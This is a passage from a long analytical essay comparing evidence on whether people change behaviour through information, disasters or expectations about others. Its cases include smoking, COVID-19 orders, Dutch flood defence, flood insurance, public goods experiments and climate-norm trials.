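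The economist Kenneth Warner tried to separate the effects of publicity and price over the whole period. He estimated that for every 100 cigarettes Americans smoked in 1987, they would have smoked 179 without the campaign against smoking if prices had followed the same path. If inflation-adjusted prices had also stayed at their 1963 level, they would have smoked 189. By these estimates, publicity accounted for 79 of the 89 cigarettes not smoked, and price for only 10.

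The 79 probably overstates the effect of information. Warner used "campaign" to cover everything that followed from concern about smoking, including changes in what people thought acceptable. His estimate also depends on how much Americans would have smoked if nobody had discovered the danger, which nobody can observe. The figures also don't mean that smokers ignore price. Adjusted for inflation, cigarette prices rose, fell and rose again, so Warner was not measuring the effect of a large and permanent tax.

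His finding does make it hard to argue that smokers changed only because the law made them. Laws against smoking in public places may even have resulted partly from that change. Three studies linked such laws to lower consumption, but none concluded that the laws had caused it, and one suggested that falling demand had made the laws easier to pass.

### Both sides of a state line

Goolsbee and Syverson could directly compare the effects of fear and law during COVID-19 because they had phone records of visits to 2.25 million American businesses, some of them close together but under different rules. In the Quad Cities area, for instance, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island were under a stay-at-home order, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa were not. Visits to businesses fell sharply on both sides of the state line.

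When Goolsbee and Syverson compared counties within the same commuting area in the same week, they estimated that the orders had about a tenth of the effect found in a naive comparison, which attributes most of the collapse to them. The naive estimate includes the effects of fear, because bad outbreaks frightened customers and prompted officials to act at the same time. Activity fell by only about 8 per cent when governments imposed the orders and rose by only about 5 per cent when they lifted them. People also moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same trade, as they would if they were trying to avoid infection.

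This method could still underestimate the effect of government orders. An order in Illinois might have alarmed people in Iowa by showing them how seriously officials took the virus, and the comparison would count their response as voluntary. But the order would have influenced Iowans by informing them, since it had no legal force over them.

### The argument over self-protection

Defenders of the incentive position can reasonably reply that these people were protecting themselves and the warnings only revealed a private incentive. None of the studies shows that anyone gave something up for strangers. The evidence from Kenya fits self-interest particularly well. Secondary-school girls who had attended the session were less likely to report an older partner but 10 percentage points more likely to report having had sex at all, as one would expect if they had learned that boys their own age were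 fairly safe.

One response is that the information session worked without any outside force. Girls in Kenyan schools without the session faced the same risk from older men, but it did not change their behavior while they were unaware of it. A government that believed only penalties and payments work would not have tried the session, which prevented pregnancies by older men at a cost of just under $100 each.

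Both sides are right about different claims. The four cases are strong evidence against the claim that people change only when others reward or penalize what they do, but weak evidence against the claim that people change mainly for their own benefit. The second claim matters more when a threat affects everyone.

### When information changes conduct

In all four cases the danger was personal, and people could reduce it on their own. The benefit also came fairly soon. Someone who avoided a crowded shop in April 2020 lowered their chance of being ill in May, and shoppers responded within weeks. Smokers had to wait much longer for most of the benefit, and smoking took decades to decline, although addiction also slowed the change.

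These conditions make a response more likely but don't guarantee one. Seat belts met all of them, but most British drivers still ignored the campaigns. Perhaps drivers had made too many safe journeys to feel at risk, whereas many men in San Francisco knew someone who was dying. The Kenyan trial suggests it also helps if the information is new and leaves people with an alternative they can accept.

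### Why a global threat is different

Even in a pandemic, people protect themselves less than would be best for everyone. Syverson told Chicago Booth, his business school, that people take care only as long as the reduction in their own risk is worth the trouble, and that they don't fully count the people they might infect. He therefore thought there was a sound economic argument for restrictions, even though he had found that the orders changed behavior only modestly.

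Suppose an evening in a bar is worth 30 to a customer. Going causes him an expected harm of 20 from infection and causes other people an expected harm of 40. He goes, although the total harm is twice what the evening is worth to him. If he then learns that the virus is twice as dangerous as he thought, he stays at home, because his own expected harm rises to 40, which is more than the evening is worth to him.

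A warning about climate change can't give people a selfish reason to act. As with the city's campaign for cleaner air, each person's share of the benefit from acting is so small that even doubling it wouldn't be enough. Some people might leave their cars at home out of concern for others, but the HIV, smoking and COVID-19 studies don't show how many would.

Information about a global threat has to work mostly by less direct routes, most obviously through voting. A driver who would not give up his car alone might still vote for a fuel tax, because it would make everyone else cut back too. His one vote is also very unlikely to decide whether he has to pay the tax, so he can vote for what he thinks is right even if he wouldn't pay for it on his own. If the tax passes, he will drive less because of an incentive that information led him to vote for.

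Information can also work through professional norms. If a few thousand specialists do the dangerous work, a warning has to persuade far fewer people, and each of them has much more influence over the outcome than a driver has over the climate. They can also pressure colleagues who ignore the danger. But an employer can replace one engineer who refuses, so the norm has to be common enough that replacements are hard to find.

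Information can also work through what people buy. American consumers turned away from aerosol sprays in the 1970s after scientists warned about the ozone layer, but they had a good, cheap substitute. When a product is harder to give up, companies may instead sell versions that reassure buyers. After magazines reported the link between smoking and cancer in the early 1950s, filter cigarettes' share of the American market rose from 1 per cent in 1952 to 38 per cent in 1957. Low-tar brands followed in the 1970s and accounted for half of all cigarette advertising by 1977. Many smokers came to believe that some cigarettes carried little or no risk, but according to the 1989 report, researchers had still not established whether the new products had done any good overall. Buyers would find it even harder to check a claim that a product was safe for the planet, because they could not expect to notice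 any difference in their own lives.

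## The case that societies act only after a disaster

People who hold the disaster view doubt that warnings about a global threat will usually persuade voters or officials to support a new law. They have a similar doubt about incentives, since a carbon tax may change what drivers do, but a legislature has to pass it first. They think officials leave the rules alone through years of expert reports, then within months of a disaster pass laws they had long refused, because people have now seen the harm for themselves.

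Taken literally, the claim is only that societies need a disaster before they act. Many people who make it also assume that a bad enough flood or epidemic will bring change. Countries that suffered a disaster and did nothing count against that assumption.

### How public attention rises and falls

In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of why concern about a problem comes and goes. His issue-attention cycle has five stages. At first the problem is already bad, but only experts and interest groups worry about it. Then dramatic events, such as the riots in American cities between 1965 and 1967, alarm the public, and people are confident that the problem can be solved quickly. Next they learn what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Smog, for instance, comes partly from cars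 that millions of people want to drive. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, some avoid a frightening subject and others get bored. Finally, the problem gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals.

Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle. Those that do usually hurt a minority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and stop being exciting once the first dramatic events have passed. Climate change has fitted this description in rich countries for most of its history. But Downs only partly supports the disaster position, because he allowed that something other than a dramatic event could start the cycle and thought that agencies created during a burst of interest almost always outlive it.

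Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested Anthony Downs's account by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. They name five areas, including defence, transport and welfare, in which activity was markedly higher after the peak decade than before it, by 66 per cent on average. Welfare had 35 changes in the 1960s and 25 between 1970 and mid-1982, but no more than 11 in any earlier decade. Housing showed no clear rise. This is an imperfect measure of policy, because a government can reorganise an agency without changing what it does, but it suggests that a short burst of attention can have lasting effects if officials use it to build an organisation.

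### From a disaster to a law

Public attention often fades before a law is passed. In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why it sometimes lasts long enough. As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster*, he described three streams of activity. In the problem stream, problems compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists propose solutions, sometimes long before there is demand for them. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups want and how politicians read the national mood. When the three come together, a policy window opens, and advocates have a short time to get their proposal passed.

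Kingdon thought that worsening statistics were often not enough to get officials' attention. A problem usually needed a push from what he called a focusing event, which could be a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland narrowed the term so that researchers could measure it. In *After Disaster*, he defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, and that either does harm or reveals a possible future harm. The harm is concentrated in one place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. He wrote "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will get.

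The Exxon Valdez oil spill shows how a disaster can lead to legislation. Congress had argued for years over who should pay for oil spills, so proposals already existed when the tanker ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. Television showed the whole country oil-covered birds and beaches, and opposing a bill became much harder for politicians. According to the publisher's summary of Birkland's book, public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made shipowners liable for much larger sums and required new tankers to have double hulls. The case also supports the incentive position, because shipping companies changed in response to the penalties and rules that Congress passed after the disaster.

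### Why slow threats alarm so few people

Psychology offers several reasons why people might act only after a disaster, but the evidence for them is uneven. The strongest evidence comes from experiments on judgement. Robert Olson's paper on slow problems lists biases that researchers have found repeatedly. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can remember an example. They think they face less risk than others do, and they resist a small loss now even when it would prevent a much larger one later. In staged emergencies, each person is less likely to help when more bystanders are present. These experiments usually last minutes and involve individuals. Researchers can't randomly assign slow threats to countries, so it is plausible but unproven that the same biases explain why governments neglect soil erosion.

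The claim that slow threats fail to trigger strong emotions is weaker. It rests mainly on a conjecture about human evolution. Olson adds that brain scans show signals running mostly from the amygdala, which he treats as the brain's centre of emotional urgency, to the areas used for planning. His conclusion that emotion can prompt reasoning but not the reverse is too strong, because people often frighten themselves by thinking about an exam or an operation that is weeks away.

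The psychologist Elke Weber has argued that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that concern about one danger crowds out concern about another. The idea came largely from surveys, and the pandemic provided a good test of it. Darrick Evensen and colleagues found that concern about climate change in Britain held up during COVID-19. Attention may be more limited than worry. Newspapers have limited front-page space, and Olson and Rejeski (2017) point out in *Blindsided by Change* that slow threats meet few of the usual criteria for news, such as novelty, conflict and immediate loss of life.

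People may also come to see gradual change as normal. In a short 1995 essay based on anecdotes, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly suggested that each generation of researchers treats the fish stocks it saw at the start of its career as the natural level, and so underestimates the long decline. Frances Moore and colleagues later found better evidence in more than two billion Twitter posts. Americans commented on unusual temperatures at first, but less often when the same temperatures returned year after year, and they seemed to judge what was normal by the previous few years. The study was observational, and people can stop remarking on the weather and still worry about the climate.

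### Flood insurance after a flood

Flood insurance in the United States is a good test of whether people respond to disasters more than to incentives or information. The federal government sets the premiums, and a flood doesn't change them. Detailed flood-risk maps are publicly available. Even so, according to *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, relatively few people in flood-prone areas have bought insurance voluntarily.

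Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, followed insurance purchases across the country through 643 large floods. After a flood, the number of policies per person in the affected communities peaked at about 9 per cent above what it would otherwise have been. It then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect any effect. The same rise and fall occurred when a community flooded again.

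One new flood should have barely changed these homeowners' estimates of their risk. Suppose a town has flooded in 5 of the past 50 years. A resident who counts all 50 years puts the yearly chance at 10 per cent, and one more flood raises that to 6 in 51, or about 12 per cent. A resident who counts only the past five years, all of them dry, puts the chance at zero. After a flood her estimate jumps to 20 per cent, and it returns to zero once the flood is more than five years old. Gallagher's homeowners behaved more like the second resident. Some may have forgotten earlier floods, while others may have moved to the town after them. Insurance fell back faster in communities whose population was growing, which suggests newcomers were part of the reason.

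Purchases also rose in communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, by about a third as much as in the flooded community. The increase was the same whether or not the two places had similar flood histories, so viewers weren't responding to what the news implied about their own risk. They were responding to information, but it was about a recent disaster, and they could have learned more from a flood map.

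The effect is also small. If 100 households in a town had insurance before the flood, about 109 had it at the peak, so even a disaster in their own town persuaded few uninsured households to buy it. Gallagher calculates that 97 per cent of insured homeowners across the country buy by choice, but the economist Carolyn Kousky later found that a sizeable part of the rise after hurricanes came from households that had to buy insurance as a condition of federal disaster aid.

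### Dutch flood defence after 1953

The 1953 flood in the Netherlands is the best example of a disaster that led to lasting change. On the night of 31 January, a storm surge broke through the dikes in the south-west of the country and killed 1,836 people. The government appointed the Delta Commission within three weeks, and parliament passed the Delta Act in 1958. Engineers closed off most of the tidal inlets in the south-west and finished the last large barrier in 1997. The commission recommended that defences for the most populated part of the coast withstand a surge expected once in 10,000 years.

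The Dutch had ample warning before the 1953 flood. Johan van Veen, an engineer at the national water agency, had been saying since the 1930s that many dikes were too low. He had also worked on plans to close the inlets, and the government had dammed one river mouth in 1950. But postwar reconstruction took priority in public spending. After the flood, van Veen became secretary of the Delta Commission, and much of its advice built on work he and his colleagues had already done. The view that societies act only after a disaster can explain why the money came in the 1950s, but not why a good plan was ready by then. That plan depended on people who had acted on a forecast.

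American homeowners had to decide every year whether to renew their insurance, so coverage fell as memories of floods faded. The Dutch made one large decision soon after their flood and had permanent organisations carry it out. Local water boards, some dating from the Middle Ages, already had the power to tax residents for dikes. Gallagher's results suggest a similar remedy for insurance, such as policies that last several years or renew automatically.

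Later Dutch planning depended less on disasters at home. In 2008 a second commission recommended preparing for higher seas, and a law that took effect in 2012 set up a dedicated fund. But Dutch officials were still responding partly to a disaster abroad, having seen from Hurricane Katrina in 2005 what a flood could do to a modern city.

### Pandemic preparedness before and after COVID-19

Public health officials often describe pandemic funding as a cycle of panic and neglect. Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency money during the Ebola epidemic of 2014, most of it to respond to that outbreak. But regular federal grants to prepare American hospitals for emergencies fell by about half between the early 2000s and 2019.

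COVID-19 didn't fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because it was worldwide, took weeks to reach the United States, and was known to officials before most of the public. DeLeo and colleagues found that it still dominated the news and the business of Congress, which passed eleven laws in response between March and August 2020, the largest providing $2 trillion. These laws paid for relief, testing and treatment, but none tried to prevent another pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues thought that Congress had not had time to learn from a crisis that was still going on. They also noted that earlier scares over bird flu and Ebola had led to fairly substantial changes in policy, though they did far less harm in the United States.

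American preparation for pandemics didn't improve much with time, even though COVID-19 had killed more than a million Americans. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion over the following decade to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress never provided anything close to that. A law passed in December 2022 created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. By the middle of 2025 the Trump administration had left the office with almost no staff, and that August it began cancelling mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

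The international record is mixed. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, which they probably would not have done without COVID-19. But they postponed the hardest part, the terms on which countries would share samples of dangerous viruses and the vaccines developed from them. The agreement could not open for signature until they had settled those terms. The United States, historically the WHO's largest funder, left the organisation in January 2026.

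South Korea did better after a much smaller disaster. An outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people there in 2015 and embarrassed the government. The country then changed its laws to let officials approve new tests quickly in an emergency and trace infected people through phone and bank card records. It used both powers within weeks of its first COVID-19 cases. The size of a disaster is a poor guide to how much a government will change afterwards.

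### Dana Fisher's case for climate shocks

The sociologist Dana Fisher accepts that the effects of most shocks fade but thinks the effects of worse ones might not. In an essay for TIME, adapted from her book *Saving Ourselves* (2024), she argues that 28 years of climate negotiations have failed and that only the suffering caused by climate disasters will create a mass movement. She calls the change she expects an "AnthroShift", in which the risk to people's lives and incomes becomes so great that they change their behavior and force governments and companies to abandon fossil fuels.

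Fisher says the risk has to be both severe and durable. The risk from COVID-19 was severe, and people changed their lives almost overnight, but vaccines made it less durable and most habits soon returned. There is no vaccine for climate change, so its risks will last. But she thinks an even greater shock will be necessary, because fossil fuel companies and their allies will resist. She also cites research suggesting that nonviolent movements succeed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population takes part. She doubts that so many people would join a climate movement without a large threat to themselves.

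Fisher's comparison with the pandemic is weaker than it looks, because people who stayed at home in 2020 were mostly protecting themselves. Her theory is also hard to test, because she doesn't say how severe a shock would have to be. If a terrible heatwave produced no mass movement, she could say that it had not been severe or durable enough. Her argument is best read as a forecast with little direct evidence, since no climate disaster has yet had the effect she predicts.

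### Disasters that change little

The main objection to the disaster position is that most disasters lead to very little change. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries over eight years, during which there were 10,976 natural hazard events. Countries with more frequent or more severe disasters were generally no more likely to improve their policies for reducing disaster risk. In Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021), Nohrstedt says that this didn't depend on how developed a country was or what kind of disaster hit it. The study is strong evidence against the idea that a disaster is usually enough to bring about change, though its averages can hide a few disasters that changed a great deal, and eight years is too short to capture a programme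 like the Dutch one.

Disasters that led to lasting rules tended to have a cause people could understand and agree on. Everyone could see that the sea had flooded over Dutch dikes and that oil had spilled from a tanker. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments knew that hijackers had got into cockpits, and airlines fitted stronger doors. By contrast, a heatwave has several causes, and climate change may only have made it more likely or more intense. An AI accident would present the same difficulty if experts disagreed about its cause.

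DeLeo and colleagues add that an event has more influence if officials can claim that nobody could have foreseen it, because they can then respond without admitting fault. That claim is harder to make about slow threats, which experts have usually predicted for decades.

A remedy also has to be ready, because officials have little time to design one before attention moves on. Van Veen's plans and Congress's oil spill bills already existed when disaster struck. When COVID-19 struck, nobody had an agreed plan for preventing the next pandemic, and Americans soon disagreed about the measures they had used against the current one. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that a single disaster rarely opens a policy window and change more often follows repeated experience of the same problem. Repetition gives specialists time to improve their proposals between disasters.

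Finally, an organised group has to keep pressing for the remedy after everyone else has lost interest. Birkland's lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare compare congressional testimony on earthquakes and hurricanes. After a specific disaster, witnesses on both subjects talked mainly about relief. At other times, hurricane witnesses still talked about relief, but earthquake witnesses talked mainly about the federal programme for reducing earthquake damage. Seismologists and engineers had that programme to defend, while hurricane prevention seems to have had no comparable lobby.

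An organised group can also prevent change. In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Australia, and within two weeks the national and state governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles. In December 2012 another gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The US Senate rejected wider background checks four months later, after the gun lobby campaigned against them. The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012), published days after the Sandy Hook killings, warned that news coverage would decline unless new events kept journalists interested.

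These conditions are hard to test because they come from looking back at well-known cases, where a remedy that passed will always look as if it had been ready. The cases also don't show that a disaster is necessary. Governments have sometimes acted without one, as they did before the year 2000, when they repaired computers that couldn't handle the new date.

Climate change poses a further difficulty because most of the benefit of a country's emissions cuts goes to other countries. Most of the successful responses protected the people who paid for them. A Dutch barrier, for example, keeps the sea out of the Netherlands whatever other countries do. A flood therefore gives a country good reason to build higher walls, but hardly any more reason than before to cut its own emissions.

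## The case that people act when they expect others to act

The expectation position holds that most people aren't purely selfish, but that neither a warning nor a flood will do much to change their behavior while they suspect everyone else will carry on as before. To change it, someone has to convince them that others will act too.

### Fifty per cent of the students in Zurich

A player who gives generously in a repeated public goods game may want to match the others, or may hope to encourage them to give more in the next round. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, separated the two motives by having 44 students at the University of Zurich play only once, in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, and every token she put into the common pot left her 0.6 of a token worse off.

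Each student first chose how many tokens to give. She then filled in a table with the amount she would give if the other three gave an average of 0, of 1, and so on up to 20. So that the tables could affect the outcome, the experimenters picked one member of each group at random and used her table instead of her first choice. If the other three had given 4, 6 and 8, their average was 6, and she gave the amount listed next to 6.

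A purely selfish student would write 0 in all 21 rows, and 13 of the 44 did. Another 22 were conditional cooperators, who wrote amounts that rose with the others' average. Six roughly matched the others' average up to 10, then gave less as it rose further. The last three fitted none of these patterns. The 22 conditional cooperators weren't responding to a material incentive, since giving always cost money and nobody could earn a reputation in a single game.

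Only four of the 22 matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less. This helps explain why giving fades in repeated games. Suppose three players each give the average of what the others gave in the previous round, while the fourth gives nothing. If the three start at 10, each sees an average of 6.7 and gives that. They then give 4.4, 3.0 and, in the fifth round, 2.0. In later work, Fischbacher and Gächter attributed the decline to people's wish to give a little less than others. Cooperation can therefore collapse even when most of the group is willing to cooperate.

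Fischbacher and colleagues tested only 44 students, but Herrmann and Thöni repeated the experiment in Russia and found a similar share of conditional cooperators. The other types were distributed differently. A more serious doubt is whether the players understood the game. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues found that many people also match the contributions of computers, which can't benefit from their generosity. The Zurich students had all answered ten test questions correctly before they played, so they could at least work out the payoffs, but some of what looks like fairness in these games may still be confusion.

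### Villages that police themselves

If one free rider can undo the cooperation of three other people, a community that depends on cooperation has to restrain free riders. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that had managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals under their own rules, in some cases for centuries. Ostrom used these cases to challenge many economists' assumption that only a government or private ownership could restrain free riders.

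In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred residents from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined violators and kept half of each fine. In Alanya, Turkey, fishermen had fought over the best sites until they agreed to draw lots for them each September and move to the next site each day. Anyone who took another man's site would be caught when that man arrived to fish, so the fishermen hardly needed inspectors.

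Ostrom listed features that the lasting arrangements shared. Everyone knew who was entitled to use the resource, and the users helped make the rules. They also watched one another or employed guards who answered to them. People who broke a rule faced graduated sanctions, with a small penalty at first and heavier ones if they did it again.

These communities used penalties, so Ostrom's evidence partly supports the incentive position and counts against the belief that cooperation can last on goodwill alone. But the first penalty was often much smaller than the gain from cheating, and a purely selfish herder would have paid it and carried on. Ostrom thought people followed the rules as long as most others did. Guards and small fines reassured them that others weren't taking advantage of them, and reminded offenders that someone was watching.

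Those who think people change only when incentives force them to must also explain why anyone enforces the rules, since a person who confronts a cheat bears the burden while everyone benefits. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that players spent their own money to punish free riders even when they got nothing back. The less a free rider had given compared with the rest of the group, the more they punished him. Devesh Rustagi and colleagues found something similar among 49 groups that managed forests in Ethiopia. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests and spent more time on patrol.

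Each of Ostrom's main cases involved between 50 and 15,000 people in a single country, who depended on the resource for their living and could see much of what their neighbours did. A driver can't see whether people on another continent are cutting their emissions, and can't fine them if they aren't.

### What people think others would pay

When people can't see what others are willing to do, they have to guess, and they seem to guess too low. The economist Peter Andre and three colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries through the Gallup World Poll in 2021 and 2022. Sixty-nine per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, respondents thought only 43 per cent of people in their country would say the same, and the average guess was too low in all 125 countries. Psychologists call this kind of shared mistake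 pluralistic ignorance.

Willingness was lowest in some of the largest emitters. Clean Energy Wire reports that it was between 40 and 49 per cent in the United States, Canada and Russia, but over 80 per cent in China. It averaged 62 per cent in the richest fifth of countries and 78 per cent in the poorest fifth.

People who expected more others to pay were more willing to pay themselves. For every 10 percentage points higher someone's guess was, they were 4.6 points more likely to say yes. If the guess caused the willingness, correcting the full 26-point underestimate would persuade about another 12 per cent of people. But willingness could instead affect the guess, because people tend to assume that others think as they do.

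Officials also underestimate how many people would contribute to climate action. Their mistake could matter more, because a minister who thinks voters won't pay has little reason to propose a tax. In *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute*, Fang, Ettinger and Innocenti (2025) asked 191 people at the assembly's 2024 meeting to guess the share of people worldwide who would contribute, and the average guess was 37 per cent. In *Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain*, Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,599 German politicians or their staff, whose guesses were 56 percentage points below the German result in the global survey.

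The same politicians' estimates were only 29 points below what Sevincer and colleagues found in an online sample of Germans. The two samples of the public therefore differed by about 27 points on the same question. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but the global survey also used live interviewers, and people find it harder to admit to a person than on a web page that they wouldn't pay. Some of the apparent pessimism about others may be a realistic allowance for people overstating their willingness to pay when an interviewer asks.

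### Does correcting the mistake change conduct?

If people hold back because they underestimate others, learning the truth should lead them to do more. The best evidence that it does comes from *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (2024). In April 2021, Andre, Boneva and colleagues asked 6,000 Americans to divide $450 between themselves and a climate charity, and carried out the choices of a random few. People who learned that 62 per cent of Americans try to fight global warming gave $12 (4.7 per cent) more than people who learned neither figure. People who learned that 79 per cent think Americans should try gave $16 more. The effect was largest among people who doubted that climate change was real or dangerous.

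Later trials have been less encouraging. *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies* (Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite, 2026) reports a trial from March 2024 with 1,587 American Democrats and Republicans. About half were told that 66 per cent of voters supported a carbon tax, and they revised their estimates almost all the way to that figure. Each participant then divided $10 between themselves and a group that lobbies for climate policy. Those who had been told the figure gave $1.97 on average and the others gave $2.19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who had underestimated support gave no more after learning the true figure, while those who had guessed correctly or too high gave about 60 cents less.

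Galdikiene and colleagues also asked how much people would want to be paid to discuss climate policy in a five-minute video call. The informed group asked for about a dollar less, but the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for factors including how much each person had donated. The researchers then invited two of the willing participants to a call, and both confirmed but did not attend.

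*Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, by Kevin Tiede and colleagues, reports five experiments with 5,081 people in Germany and the United States that compared what people say with what they do. In one of them, according to Milligan (2026) in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*, 37 per cent of people said they would give 1 per cent of their household income to the environmental charity WWF, but 4 per cent did so when they had the chance. Participants guessed on average that 34 per cent would say they would donate, which was nearly right, but they thought 23 per cent would actually donate. If people overestimate how much others do, telling them the true figure is discouraging.

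In two further experiments, Tiede and colleagues told some people that 68 per cent of participants were willing to donate. This made them more likely to say they would donate too, but had no clear effect on whether they did. This was a hard test because 1 per cent of a household's income is a lot to give away during an online survey, and so few people donated that a small increase would be hard to detect. In a University of Erfurt press release, Tiede argues that the main task may be to make climate-friendly behavior easier, because most people already support it.

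Barnfield and colleagues surveyed 2,801 Germans twice in 2021, about two weeks apart. According to the University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little*, people who had underestimated support for climate action and were told the real level still remembered it at the second survey, but learning it had changed neither their own views nor their plans. The surveys measured only opinions and intentions, not actions.

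These trials suggest that a campaign to publicise support for climate action probably would not change behaviour much, but they are weaker evidence against conditional cooperation. The Zurich students responded to money that other players had contributed, whereas in most of these trials people learned what strangers thought or said. Someone who would pay if others paid has good reason to ignore a poll in which others merely say they would. Letters comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours' are based on actual behaviour, and they have had small but real effects. But if people wait until they see others act, someone still has to act first.

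### How many people have to go first

A small group that acts first can sometimes get everyone else to follow. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large that group must be. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face, and each person typed a name for it. Partners earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

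The researchers then added a committed minority, people working for them who always typed a different name. In five groups this minority made up at most 21 per cent of the group, and it failed. On average, only 6 per cent of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where the minority was between 25 and 31 per cent, most players switched, and in some groups all of them did. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more member than the one that failed.

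The change is sharp because a modest increase in the minority's size makes each player much more likely to switch. Suppose each player remembers her last 12 partners and uses whichever name most of them used. With a minority of 15 per cent, the chance that at least seven of the 12 belonged to it is about one in 1,500. With 25 per cent, it is about one in 70. Each player who switches also makes others more likely to switch, because they meet the new name more often. If the minority is too small, a player who switches meets so many people using the old name that she changes back before anyone follows her.

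Centola and colleagues warn that the 25 per cent figure doesn't apply to every social change, though campaigners sometimes quote it as if it did. In their model the figure varies with how much people remember, and emotional attachment to an old habit could raise it. The experiment also differs from climate change in a more basic way, because nobody in it had a reason to free ride. People gained by switching once most of their group had adopted the new name, whereas a country can still save money by not cutting its emissions after most of the world has done so.

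### Why agreement among citizens doesn't settle what rivals expect

Some rivals are more like Centola's players, who wanted to do what the others did, and some are more like free riders. Suppose two companies are developing a dangerous technology, and each can hold back or go ahead. The table gives one company's payoff.

| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
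| Go ahead | 7 | 4 |

Here the company would rather hold back if its rival does, but holding back is the better choice only if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above 57 per cent. If being left behind were worth −20 instead of 0, the chance would have to be above 89 per cent. If going ahead alone were worth 13 instead of 7, the company would go ahead whatever it expected its rival to do, and only a penalty or a reward could stop it.

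A poll of citizens does little to create that confidence. Voters in two countries may both want restraint, and may even know that they agree, but each government still has to judge what the other will do, and the other may ignore its voters or work in secret. A company answers to investors and customers as well as the public, and may expect a competitor to take any business it gives up. More rivals make the problem worse. If a company thinks each of its five competitors is 90 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that all five will is only 59 per cent.

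One cheat also does more harm among rival states than in a village. A herder in Törbel who sent an extra cow to the pasture took a little grass from everyone, and his neighbours could count the cows and fine him before the damage was serious. A state that secretly builds a decisive weapon could leave its rivals no chance to respond. Governments willing to match their rivals' restraint therefore need inspections or some other way to see what those rivals are doing in time to respond.

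## Field trials that compare information, social norms and payment

Governments can't inspect every household, so they try to change what people do at home by sending leaflets, telling people how they compare with their neighbours, and offering payments or threatening fines. Several teams have pooled the results of field trials of these methods, mostly for habits that affect the climate. They disagree about whether persuasion alone has any effect.

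### One set of trials and three averages

In *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action*, Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues (2019) collected 83 studies with 144 separate estimates and about 3.1 million observations. They looked for trials that measured what people did, such as how much water they used or food they threw away, rather than what they said they would do. They excluded any trial that used money or regulation. The remaining methods included energy-saving tips, reports on what neighbours were doing, appeals to social responsibility, help with setting goals, and nudges, which change the setting in which people choose, for instance by moving a recycling bin closer.

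The average effect was 0.093 standard deviations, which is very small. A randomly chosen person who received one of these interventions would do better than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 53 per cent of the time, when chance alone would give 50. (Nisa and colleagues put this probability at 6.6 per cent, but their calculation leaves out the last step.)

Small trials raise even this average considerably. More than half of the estimates came from trials with at most 100 people per group, where the effect averaged 0.335. In trials with at least 500 people per group, it averaged 0.028. In the earlier example of an energy-saving letter, an effect of 0.028 would mean a saving of less than 1 per cent. Trials on volunteers also found effects about seven times as large as those in trials on people who had not signed up.

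Half of the interventions lasted a week or less. Fifteen studies checked whether the effects persisted afterwards, and on average Nisa and colleagues found no clear lasting benefit, though the margin of error was wide enough that a moderate one is possible. The effects of a few comparisons with neighbours did last. In one trial, households sent a single message about water use were still using 1.3 per cent less than the control group more than two years later. In another, households received comparisons of their energy use for two years, and the savings shrank by only 10 to 20 per cent a year after the messages stopped.

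Van der Linden and Goldberg (2020), in *Alternative meta-analysis of behavioral interventions to promote action on climate change*, got an average effect of 0.204 from the same data. They changed only the method for estimating how much the true effect varies between trials, which determines how much weight each trial gets.

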